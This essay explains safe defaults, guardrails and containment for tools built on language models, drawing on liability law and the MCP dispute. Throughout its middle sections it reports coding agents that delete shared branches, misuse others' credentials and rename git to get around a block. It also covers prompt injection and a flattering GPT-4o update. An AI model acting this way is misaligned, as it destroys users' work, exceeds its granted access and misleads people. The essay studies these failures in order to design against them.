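# Safe defaults in tools whose components can fail in ways nobody can list in advance

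## What a safe default is, and what changes when a component can fail in unlisted ways

A safe default is a behaviour of a tool that protects users from serious harm even if they pay no attention or make an ordinary mistake. Examples include a word processor that saves a draft every few minutes and a phone that locks after a minute on the table. A careful user could save the draft or lock the phone by hand, but the designer does not rely on that. The idea is old in programming. Some languages stop a program that tries to read past the end of a list, while others let it read whatever memory lies beyond. Safe defaults have become harder to design since companies began to build language models, which produce text in reply to text, into tools that act on files, accounts and servers. The designer of ordinary software can usually list how each part might fail and decide in advance what should happen,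 but nobody can write such a list for a language model.

### The terms

Here, a tool is any software that someone uses to get something done, such as a calendar application, a programming language, a library (ready-made code that other programmers build on) or a protocol (the rules by which programs exchange messages). The user is whoever relies on the tool. A calendar's user is the person with the appointments, and a library's user is the developer whose program calls it, or a language model that calls it directly. A component is a part of a tool whose output the rest of the tool acts on. For example, a map application draws a route starting from the position its satellite receiver gives, so the receiver is a component, and an error in that position becomes an error in the route.

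A default is what a tool does when the user has chosen nothing. For example, a printer whose settings nobody has opened still prints on either one side of the paper or both. A default can be unsafe, as when a file-sharing service makes every new folder visible to anyone who has the link.

A guardrail is a check that inspects an input, an output or an action and can block it. A spam filter is one example, and every spam filter lets some junk through. Containment limits what an output can affect, regardless of the output's content. For example, a guest account on a family computer cannot delete the owner's photographs, whichever program the guest runs. A guardrail can stop only the dangers it detects, while containment does not depend on detection. An override is a deliberate way to switch a protection off, such as the browser button that opens a page despite a security warning.

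One product can have all of these. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model write and run code on a developer's machine. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* came out in March 2026, the program asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It also had a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the model's commands cannot reach the rest of the machine (containment), and a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions" that turned off all approval requests (an override). The new auto mode added a guardrail, a second model that judges the riskier actions before they run. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

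### Slips, misuse and wrong output

People use the word "mistake" for at least three different events, and a protection against one of them may do nothing for the others.

A slip is a mistake made by the user. Someone means to reply to one colleague but replies to the whole department, or drags a folder into the bin along with the file beside it. An undo button helps so much here because the user's intention was fine and only the action was wrong.

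Misuse of a library is a developer's mistake. Suppose a developer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who types a fragment of database language can then change what the command does, even though the library works exactly as its manual describes. The people harmed are mostly customers whose records leak, who had no part in the error and can't be helped by an undo button. A library that accepts the visitor's text only as data, never as part of the command, would have prevented the leak.

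A component can also produce wrong output when nobody has made a mistake. The satellite receiver may report a position a kilometre from the true one even though the driver and the developer have both done everything right. The rest of the tool must either detect the error, which requires some standard for what a correct output would be, or tolerate it undetected.

### What a specification makes possible

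Engineers call that standard a specification. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a statement of what a task should achieve and a description of how to verify the result. The request "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it for x.

A database query engine is an example of an ordinary component. A parser turns the query into a structured form, an optimizer looks for a fast way to carry it out, and a third part runs the plan. The optimizer may change how long the query takes but must never change the answer, so a tester can compare results with and without a given optimization. A developer who calls the database can also list the ways the call might fail. The database may reject the query as malformed, return an error code, time out, or return the wrong rows. The developer can handle each of the first three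 with a few lines of code that show a message, stop, or try again. Wrong rows are harder to detect because they produce no error, but tests with known answers catch many of them.

Most ordinary software, like a language model, has no complete specification. Stoica and colleagues point out that text editors, chat applications and operating systems get by with tests that cover the common inputs, because a crash does little harm and the user restarts the program. Randomness alone doesn't set language models apart either, since an engineer can specify a queue with random arrivals exactly and then use statistics to check whether a real one conforms.

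A language model differs because it accepts and can return any text, and because each request serves as its own specification, usually a poor one. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" leaves open whether Venice is in Italy or California, whether Paris is in France or Texas, and whether the traveller means to fly or drive. The user can clarify that question with a few words, but a few words can't fully specify "Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style". Even when a question is clear, the user may be unable to check the answer. Someone who asks for the longest river in the world probably cannot tell that "Mississippi" is wrong.

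AI companies write long documents about how their models should behave, but these may not fully supply the missing specification. Checking an answer against one seems to require interpretation, unlike checking a root of an equation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other, and put them to twelve models. In over 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. The researchers also gave three models the full text of OpenAI's published Model Spec and asked them to judge whether particular answers complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The requests were designed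 to be hard, so these figures do not show how often everyday requests fall into a gap in the specification.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of programs that combine conventional algorithms with machine predictions, names four broad families of failure for components that generate text. The component can produce a fluent and specific falsehood. Text from an attacker can redirect it. Its output can vary between calls or change when the supplier updates the model. Its errors can enter later training data or later inputs. These families are useful headings for a reviewer, but they are much too broad to be failure modes that a developer can write code for. A timeout is one event with one or two sensible responses, whereas "the model stated a falsehood" covers every possible false sentence.

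Two episodes at OpenAI show how a list of expected failures can miss one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the harmless one. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. Engineers eventually traced the main cause to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses and two thirds of the uses of "goblin", but the habit had spread to answers given without it. A test plan written before the release would probably not have checked for this.

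The other episode is more worrying because the failure was already known. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, all of which its Model Spec discouraged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. So a list of failures can fall short because nobody thought of a failure or because nobody tested for one already on the list.

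### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running commands or sending messages. The security consultancy NCC Group explains in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that the model writes the name of a function and the values to use with it, and the surrounding program carries out the call. If the model writes the wrong name or values, the program carries out the wrong action.

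Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that a model treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. For example, a shopping agent reading product reviews might find an instruction in one of them to buy the most expensive item. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which "inherently does not distinguish" instructions from data. The agency recommends thinking of the model as a deputy whom outsiders can trick into using its authority for them.

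### The deleted branches

Programmers usually keep their code in a repository under git, a system that records changes. A branch is a separate line of work within the repository. Each programmer has a local copy on their own machine, and the team shares a remote copy on a server. Deleting a branch locally affects only that programmer's copy, while deleting it on the remote removes it from the copy everyone relies on.

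Anthropic has published several cases adapted from its internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote, wrote a pattern to select the ones to remove, and issued a delete command. This requires command-line access and stored credentials that the server accepts. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, that the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the local branches.

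The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a live production database. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes another case, in which the model lacked a login for the code-hosting site GitHub, found a token that it was aware belonged to someone else, and used it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites similar admissions from the Chinese developer Moonshot and from OpenAI. In OpenAI's case, a model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

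Such behaviour is much more common in some settings than in others. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 tasks that involve no attacker and ran four agent products on them about 7,500 times in all. In one task, similar to the branch case, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and the only backup of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. Across all tasks, three of the products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. The fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. These tasks were designed to contain traps, whereas Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions. In their scenario where a colleague's credentials were within reach, the models misused them 1% to 6% of the time.

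Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the same delete command could come from any of them:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent has the user's goal right but goes further than the user would approve. It deletes shared branches because they look stale.
- An honest mistake: the agent is wrong about what the action will touch. It takes the branches for the user's own.
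- Prompt injection: somebody has planted a line in a project file that tells the agent to delete them.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, which the deletion happens to serve. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see this in practice.

In practice the categories can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to both overeagerness and a misinterpreted instruction, and the second sounds more like an honest mistake. Lim and Neo distinguish overeager models from scheming ones by whether the model is still serving the user's goal, and one of their overeager examples got around a block on git commands by giving git another name. Someone who saw only that command might well classify it differently. The remedy is the same whichever category applies, since Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action.

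### Whose mistake was it?

The user said "old branches" and did not say which copy. Some evidence suggests that a fuller request would have helped. When Qu and colleagues stated explicitly in the request what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never overstepped; on the same tasks without the statement, it did so 17.1% of the time. But people rarely list what is off limits when they ask for tidying, and not every model follows a written rule. Lim and Neo added an explicit ban on bypassing file protections to a project's instruction file. Two of the three models they tested stopped bypassing them entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued.

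The developer who assembled the agent gave a component with no complete specification a credential that could destroy shared work. NCC Group compares a language model to an overconfident intern, and argues that the only real protection is to deny it access to anything one wouldn't trust an intern with. In the developer's defence, an agent that cannot upload finished work is much less useful, and a credential that allows uploads will often also allow the agent to delete branches.

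The model took the broader reading of an ambiguous phrase and acted on it without asking for clarification. But the remote branches may well have been old, and the request didn't exclude them. By what standard was the output wrong?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers, tool providers and users. That division is reasonable, but it leaves open what should happen when one party does its part badly, and here every party did. One more word from the user, a narrower credential, or a question from the model before it ran the command would have saved the branches. Which of these should the design have relied on?

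## Deciding whether the user or the tool should carry the cost of a mistake

In the case of the deleted branches, the design could have relied on the user to write a clearer request, or on a credential that couldn't delete shared work. Relying on the user requires no extra work from the tool's maker and keeps the tool flexible, whereas building a safeguard into the tool takes design effort and usually removes something that somebody wants. Programmers have argued about this choice since the early 1960s, and lawyers have had much the same argument about tyres and machinery.

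The case for moving the burden of mistakes from the user to the tool has four premises. People make mistakes at a fairly steady rate however skilled they are, one change to a design protects every user, designers know the hazards better than users do, and warnings lose their effect over time. All four generally hold, but some exceptions matter a lot for language models.

### Skilled people still make mistakes

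In 1988 a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands to Phobos 1, a Soviet probe on its way to Mars. The faulty command started a test sequence intended only for use on the ground, and the probe began to tumble and never recovered. *Science* magazine attributed the loss to "malignant bad luck", but Donald Norman, who studies how people use machines, blamed a command language in which one missing letter could do so much damage. He argues that if radio noise had garbled the same command, nobody would have blamed the controllers, and engineers would have asked why the designers had left out error-correcting codes, the standard protection against noise. Norman thinks that human error is at least as predictable as noise and that designers should plan for it in the same way.

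This is an analogy, and Norman gives no error rates for it. In his later essay *Human Error?*, he writes that investigators blame human error for over 90% of industrial accidents, and he takes such a high share as a sign that the real cause lies elsewhere. The share might be that high only because most accidents involve a person near the end of the chain of events. His example of a New York ferry that hit a pier in January 2013, injuring 80 people, is more convincing. The captain had switched the controls to another mode to deal with a vibration, and later tried to dock believing they were in the normal mode. Professional training did not prevent the mistake, and a similar accident had happened a few years before.

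"Steady" is a slight exaggeration, since Norman also points out that researchers can specify in advance which conditions make errors more likely. But this supports his argument, because the designer controls some of those conditions.

*The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare's (1980) Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that he designed in the early 1960s for a small British computer manufacturer. Whenever a program asked for an item in an array, which is a numbered list of values, the machine first checked that the item's number was within the range the programmer had declared. A request for item 11 of a ten-item array therefore produced an error message instead of whatever was stored next in memory.

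These checks took time at every access. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off once a program was in regular use. They unanimously said no, because they already knew how often such errors turned up in finished programs and that an undetected one could be disastrous.

But the company's customers had not always wanted protection. In 1963 Hoare passed on their request to relax the rule that programmers must declare every variable, which lets the compiler catch misspelt names. The committee in charge of the language refused. Customers seem to have valued the check that caught errors they had seen for themselves, and resented the one they noticed mainly as extra typing. If so, when a designer asks users how much protection they want, their answer will depend on which accidents they have already had.

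### One change protects every user

Suppose that 10,000 people use a library and each makes 100 risky calls to it. Assume, to keep the arithmetic easy, that one risky call in 1,000 contains a mistake. Together, the users make about 1,000 mistakes in a million risky calls. If the mistakes are independent, each user has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of making at least one. So roughly nine users in ten never make a mistake, and will honestly report that the library is fine if you are careful.

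| What changes | Expected mistakes in a million risky calls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Training halves everyone's error rate | 500 |
| Everyone becomes ten times as careful | 100 |
| The library prevents 99% of the mistakes | 10 |

Training also has to start again with each new user, while a change to the library protects people who haven't heard of the problem.

The protection has costs too. Let *n* be the number of risky calls, *p* the share that contain a mistake, *r* the share of mistakes that the protection prevents, and *H* the average harm from one mistake. Let *c* be the cost that the protection adds to every call and *D* the one-off cost of designing it. The change is worth making when

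*n*(*prH* − *c*) > *D*.

If a million calls contain 1,000 mistakes, each mistake wastes an hour of work, and a protection prevents 90% of them, the protection saves 900 hours. Designing it takes 500 hours, which leaves 400 hours, or 1.44 seconds per call. If the protection delays each call by more than that, it takes more time than it saves. If each mistake instead destroys a 40-hour week of work, the protection can delay each call by about two minutes and still be worth having. An array check on a modern processor takes around a billionth of a second, which is well within both limits. Asking a person for approval takes several seconds, which may be too long.

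The numbers look worse when a language model makes the calls. The models that Lim and Neo tested misused a colleague's credentials at ten to sixty times the rate in this example, although the scenario made misuse tempting. The mistakes may also not be independent. Developers have different habits, but 10,000 agents running on the same model could all start making the same mistake when the supplier updates it.

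A single change can also spread a designer's mistake to many users. Unlike a bad habit, which harms mainly the people who have it, a bad default harms everyone who leaves it alone. The formula accounts for this only if the designer estimates *r* honestly.

### Designers know the hazards, but not always the users

In ACM Queue's *Programmers are People, Too*, the software designer Ken Arnold argues that people who finish designing a library are by then among the world's leading experts on its task, while its users just want the task done and hardly ever read the documentation. Even confident users can be wrong. The C language once let programmers mark which values the machine should keep in its fastest storage, on the theory that they knew which ones mattered most. Compilers almost always chose better, and Arnold suspects that all compilers now ignore the marks.

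A well-known name for this kind of design is the "pit of success", a phrase Rico Mariani of Microsoft used in an October 2003 talk. He wanted customers to fall into good practice without trying, and counted it as Microsoft's failure whenever its platform made it easy to get into trouble. *The Pit of Success*, a post by Mariani's colleague Brad Abrams, shows that the phrase was originally about speed. Engineers had made Microsoft's programming platform faster, but the company's in-house applications barely benefited because other problems outweighed the gains. A performance team then spent a few days on one of those applications and improved it more than all the platform work had. Abrams did not blame the application's developers, because the platform's design had led them to the wrong approach.

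In *Falling Into The Pit of Success*, on Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood later extended the idea to all kinds of applications. He wants wrong actions to be "annoying (but not impossible)". Speed is fairly easy to agree on, but people who use a tool for different purposes may disagree about which actions are wrong.

One reader of Abrams's post objected that when designers make the right way obvious, they make it obvious to themselves. Abrams conceded this and said Microsoft employed specialists to run usability studies, in which designers watched from behind one-way glass as developers struggled with libraries the designers had thought were good. Designers who understand the hazards don't automatically understand the users, so they have to study the users separately.

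The user also knows things that the designer doesn't. The designer of a coding agent knows far better than most users what a delete command can destroy, but can't know which of a particular team's branches still matter. When the tool contains a language model, even the designer's knowledge of the hazards is incomplete, though it is probably still better than the user's, particularly about what the tool's credentials allow.

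A warning works only if the person notices, understands and believes it, and remembers it at the right moment. People who see the same message many times a day tend to approve it without reading. A rare warning may work better, but it still leaves the dangerous action available to anyone who misreads it.

### Speed, freedom and "trust the programmer"

The designers of C, the language behind most operating systems, took nearly the opposite view from Hoare's. *Programming Language C* (Keaton, 2020) sets out the principles that have guided the C standards committee. The list describing the "spirit of C" begins with "Trust the programmer", followed by the rule that the language shouldn't prevent programmers from doing what needs doing.

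Part of the reason is speed. For many operations, the C standard lets each machine do whatever it does most efficiently, so that a simple line of code doesn't expand into a long series of instructions. Another reason is that some legitimate work looks exactly like a mistake. Software that runs a new graphics card has to write to particular memory addresses, and a language that forbids writing to arbitrary addresses would prevent this.

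Hoare's customers are a good reply to the argument that checks make programs too slow. They ran array checks on machines thousands of times slower than a modern phone, and wanted to keep the checks. Their example is a less complete reply to the argument that checks limit what programmers can write, since graphics drivers need operations that the checks forbid, however fast the checks are. The usual solution is to check by default and let the programmer switch the check off in a marked part of the code. Languages that do this for memory have reduced a whole class of security flaws.

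The C committee has partly moved away from trusting the programmer. At a 2007 meeting in London, it recorded that this goal was "outdated" for people working on security and safety, although it kept the phrase. *The C Standard charter*, a newer charter by Seacord, Łukasiewicz and colleagues, instead lists a principle named "Allow programming freedom", which Łukasiewicz (2024) traces back to the old wording. Programmers should still be able to bypass safety checks when they must, but the language should minimize the need to do so.

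The old attitude persists in places. An ACM Queue critique of the 2023 standard describes a new annotation that lets a programmer promise that the program will never reach a certain point. The compiler may then delete the code there, including any instructions for handling the situation if the programmer is wrong.

### Experts and paternalism

Some people object to protection even when it imposes little burden, because they want to decide for themselves. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness 2014), an article on American product liability law, counts personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety. On this view, people have a right to take up risky activities and buy dangerous products, including ones that are less safe because they are cheaper.

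In the worked example, a mistake wastes an hour, and a protection that prevents 90% of mistakes saves the average user 3.24 seconds per call. An expert who errs ten times less often saves only 0.32 seconds. If the protection adds one second to each call, it saves the average user time overall but slows the expert down. Experts who complain about safety features may therefore be right about their own case.

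I find two replies in this literature, though neither disposes of the objection completely.

Arnold suggests putting expert features in a separate section marked "expert", much as a car keeps its engine under the bonnet. Most drivers never open the bonnet, but those who want to know where it is can find it easily. He admits that making a feature awkward to use won't by itself keep programmers away from it. If destroying a file takes several deliberate steps, they will write a shortcut that performs them all at once, and Arnold says he would do the same.

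The other reply is that autonomy covers risks to oneself. A climber who buys a light rope accepts a personal risk, but a developer who pastes a visitor's text into a database command accepts a risk on behalf of customers who have never heard of the library. When someone else bears the loss, the developer's freedom to be careless matters much less. Like those customers, the colleagues who relied on the deleted branches were exposed to a risk that someone else had accepted for them.

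### Protection that makes people careless

A protection can also give people false confidence. An array check stops a program from reading item 11 of a ten-item array, but does nothing if the program reads item 7 when it needed item 6. A developer who thinks the language is "safe" may stop testing for the second kind of error. Part of the remedy is for designers to say which mistakes the protection covers and avoid calling the whole tool safe.

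Risk compensation is a stronger version of the worry, in which people respond to protection by taking more risks. In the best-known case for it, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and shifted some of the harm to pedestrians. But in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt use reduced deaths overall, although by less than the American government had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving.

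Users who feel protected may become more careless, an effect called risk compensation. If a protection stops a fraction *r* of mistakes from causing harm, and users make *m* times as many mistakes because they feel protected, total harm increases only if *m* is more than 1/(1 − *r*). That means users would have to make more than 100 times as many mistakes with a protection that stops 99% of them, but only 43% more with one that stops 30%. Risk compensation is therefore mainly an argument against weak protections, especially ones that look strong.

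Protection can make users less careful only if they know about it. Few programmers think about array bounds checks while they work, so the checks probably don't change how carefully they write code. But someone who knows that a filter reviews an agent's commands might well give the agent access to more files.

### How engineers and courts settle it

ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, sets the order in which designers should reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and other protective devices, and information for the user last. The designer of a paper cutter first looks for a way to feed the paper that keeps hands away from the blade. If some danger remains, the designer fits a guard. A label covers only the danger that remains after that, and can't substitute for the guard. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to give it a credential that can't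 delete shared branches, then check its delete commands, and only then tell users to word their requests carefully.

American law has moved in the same direction. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of product law from the 1960s, let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. Its successor, the Restatement (Third) of 1998, dropped that assumption, and under it a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough when a designer can reasonably remove the risk.

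FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a case that depended on this difference. A man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. He mounted it anyway, and the tyre exploded, causing permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the man, even though he had ignored the instruction that would have protected him. The word "reasonably" still matters, because courts weigh what a safer design would cost and how much usefulness it would take away. The C programmers' concerns are therefore relevant here too.

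The European Union has now extended no-fault liability to software explicitly, in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), also known as the Product Liability Directive or Directive 2024/2853. Under no-fault liability, a victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive's preamble covers several of the arguments above:

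- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that the behaviour causes.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court should presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The victim need not explain how an AI system works.

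The last two points make the manufacturer carry much of the cost of not knowing what a component will do. Under what lawyers call the development risk defence, a manufacturer may escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries can depart from this rule, and Finland plans to go on excluding the defence while Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defence looks weak for an agent that deletes too much, since AI companies have published examples of that failure. It might be stronger for a kind of failure that nobody had yet recorded.

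The protection has large gaps. Under the directive, private individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. The programmers who lost their branches would therefore get nothing, while someone who lost family photographs because an agent deleted them might have a claim if they could not be restored for free. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, and the directive would not shift lost money back to the seller.

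Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve others that had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, the government had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

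### The Model Context Protocol dispute

A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) involved most of these arguments. MCP, which Anthropic created, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Sometimes the outside tool is a program on the same machine, and the application starts it by running a command from its settings. Anthropic's official development kits, which provide ready-made code for building such applications, run whatever command the settings contain. This is convenient and fairly harmless as long as only the machine's owner can change the settings. It becomes dangerous when a developer builds an application that lets strangers, or text a model has read, influence those settings.

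The security company OX Security found the behaviour in one application, suspected a library that the application used, and finally traced the behaviour to Anthropic's own kits. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it a design flaw that every developer who builds on the kits inherits without knowing. Anthropic and the library's makers both answered that the behaviour was expected. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic does not treat it as a vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission" to change a file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of starting programs and to say that developers are responsible for securing their code.

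OX's reply is close to the second and third premises. Its researchers argue that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same risk separately. They say a single change to the kits would have protected everyone downstream.

OX also says that the kits have had more than 150 million downloads and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. I put little weight on these figures because OX sells products that detect the problem, automated systems download the same software repeatedly, and "up to" marks an upper limit. OX's reports to affected projects are stronger evidence. It made over 30, which led to at least ten entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Separate teams had made much the same mistake, as the first premise predicts, but we can't work out a rate without knowing how many teams got it right.

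Anthropic's argument is strongest for a developer working on their own machine, who chose the application and can see and refuse the request. OX's own findings partly support this, since it lists five coding tools as vulnerable but found only one that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user. Even in this case, the argument depends on the developer reading the request properly. It is much weaker for an application on a public server, where the person supplying the setting may be the attacker and the owner isn't there to be asked.

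OX's remedy is less simple than the company suggests. OX proposes that the kits start only programs declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list. But one of the products in OX's table already had such a list, and attackers could get around it. The feature is also meant to start whatever program the developer chooses, so shortening the list to improve protection would break more legitimate uses. Jake Moore of the security firm ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix might be hard to make without breaking things.

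Even so, I think OX makes the better argument about who should carry the burden. The kits could start only programs the developer had named in advance, and require a clearly labelled option for anything that arrives while the application is running. Some developers would switch the option on without thinking, and some existing applications would need changes. But developers who never needed the option, probably the majority, would be safe without having to know about the risk.

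### When to move the burden

A designer can start by asking who would be harmed by a mistake. If bystanders would be harmed, or the harm would be permanent, the tool should guard against the mistake unless the protection would make it nearly useless. If the only person at risk is the one who made the choice, and an undo button would repair the damage, there is a good case for letting them proceed without interference.

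In intermediate cases, the designer has to weigh the harm that the protection prevents against the delay it adds to every call and the work of building it. The error rate should come from records of what users did, since nine in ten users in the example would have sincerely denied that there was a problem. If the protection is weak, the designer should also allow for the carelessness it may encourage.

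The designer should then ask whether the tool can prevent the harm without knowing what the user wants. An array bounds check can, because no correct program needs the eleventh item of a ten-item array. When a tool deletes old branches, though, only the team knows which ones it still needs, so the user has to keep the decision. The tool can still limit what a wrong decision destroys. For example, the agent in Anthropic's log should start with a credential that cannot delete anything on the remote. A user who wants the shared branches deleted can supply a broader credential for that job.

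## Writing a safety requirement when the failures cannot be listed

Suppose the team that lost its branches tries to prevent a repeat by giving its coding agent a credential that does not allow it to delete anything on the shared server. The agent may still be able to destroy the work the team wanted to protect. Git's force-push command overwrites a branch with different contents but keeps its name, so a server may treat it as an update and allow it.

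A designer can write a safety requirement by listing the ways a component can fail and deciding how to handle each one, for example by blocking delete commands and force-pushes. Or the designer can name the harm, here the permanent loss of shared work, and require that nothing the component outputs can cause it.

Engineers have an established method for listing hardware failures, called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they write down how each part of a machine can fail and what would follow. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and its maker has often measured how frequently each happens. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the method suits neither ordinary software nor machine learning. Hardware parts break at random, whereas software fails because of flaws in its design, so it has no meaningful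 failure rate to look up. Khlaaf recommends starting from hazards and stating the conditions in which the system should work. Without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess.

### The requirement in symbols

Let *Y* be the set of all outputs the component could produce, and let *f* be the rest of the tool, so that *f*(*y*) is what happens in the world when the component outputs *y*. Call a result safe if the named harm has not occurred. Bounding harm then means requiring

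safe(*f*(*y*)) for every *y* in *Y*.

For a language model, *Y* is the set of all texts it could write, however unlikely. Two outputs that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as when an agent reads a private file and then sends an email, so *y* has to stand for everything the model outputs in a session. The result also depends on the initial state of the files and servers, so the designer has to say which initial states the requirement covers.

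A weaker requirement allows some risk:

P(*f*(*y*) is unsafe) ≤ *e*,

where P is the probability over the outputs that the model produces in actual use.

The stronger requirement doesn't mention how the model behaves, so nobody has to test the model to show that the requirement is met. All the evidence concerns *f*: the permissions attached to a credential, the settings of a server, or a proof about the code between the model and the world. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* for a gate that approves or rejects proposed actions. The gate must determine which actions are safe without relying on whatever proposes them, it must have a safe fallback, and no action may reach the world by another route. Under these conditions, the limit on risk stays the same whatever proposes the actions, even if an adversary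 replaces the model halfway through.

Checking the weaker requirement takes trials of the model itself. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent does harm in fewer than one session in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and showing fewer than one in a million takes about three million. The trials must also resemble actual use, which an attacker can change at will, and they must be repeated for each new version of the model. For a product with 10,000 daily sessions, a rate below one in a thousand could still mean up to ten harmful sessions a day on average.

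Retries can raise the chance that a dangerous action gets approved. Suppose that a check wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions, and that an agent whose action is rejected tries another. Wan and colleagues calculate that if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action is approved is 40% over ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% over fifty. If the check errs on either all of the attempts or none of them, the chance stays at 5%. A designer who has measured only the 5% error rate doesn't know whether the errors are independent.

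Probabilities may still be the best anyone can offer for some dangers. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) agree that nobody can list an agent's failures at design time, and conclude that testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. But the guarantees they propose are also probabilistic. They want separate checks on an agent's plan, surroundings and physical movements. If each check holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. Estimating that 99% figure is an unsolved problem, because each step an agent takes affects the next and the observations are not independent.

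A tool could meet the stronger requirement perfectly by throwing away everything the model writes, so the designer also needs to say what the tool must still be able to do.

### Components that may do anything

Computer scientists have worked for decades with failures that cannot be listed in advance. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The generals represent components of a computer system, and the traitors represent faulty ones, such as a sensor that sends different readings to different processors. The paper requires all the loyal generals to adopt the same plan regardless of what the traitors do, and it does not list the ways a component can fail.

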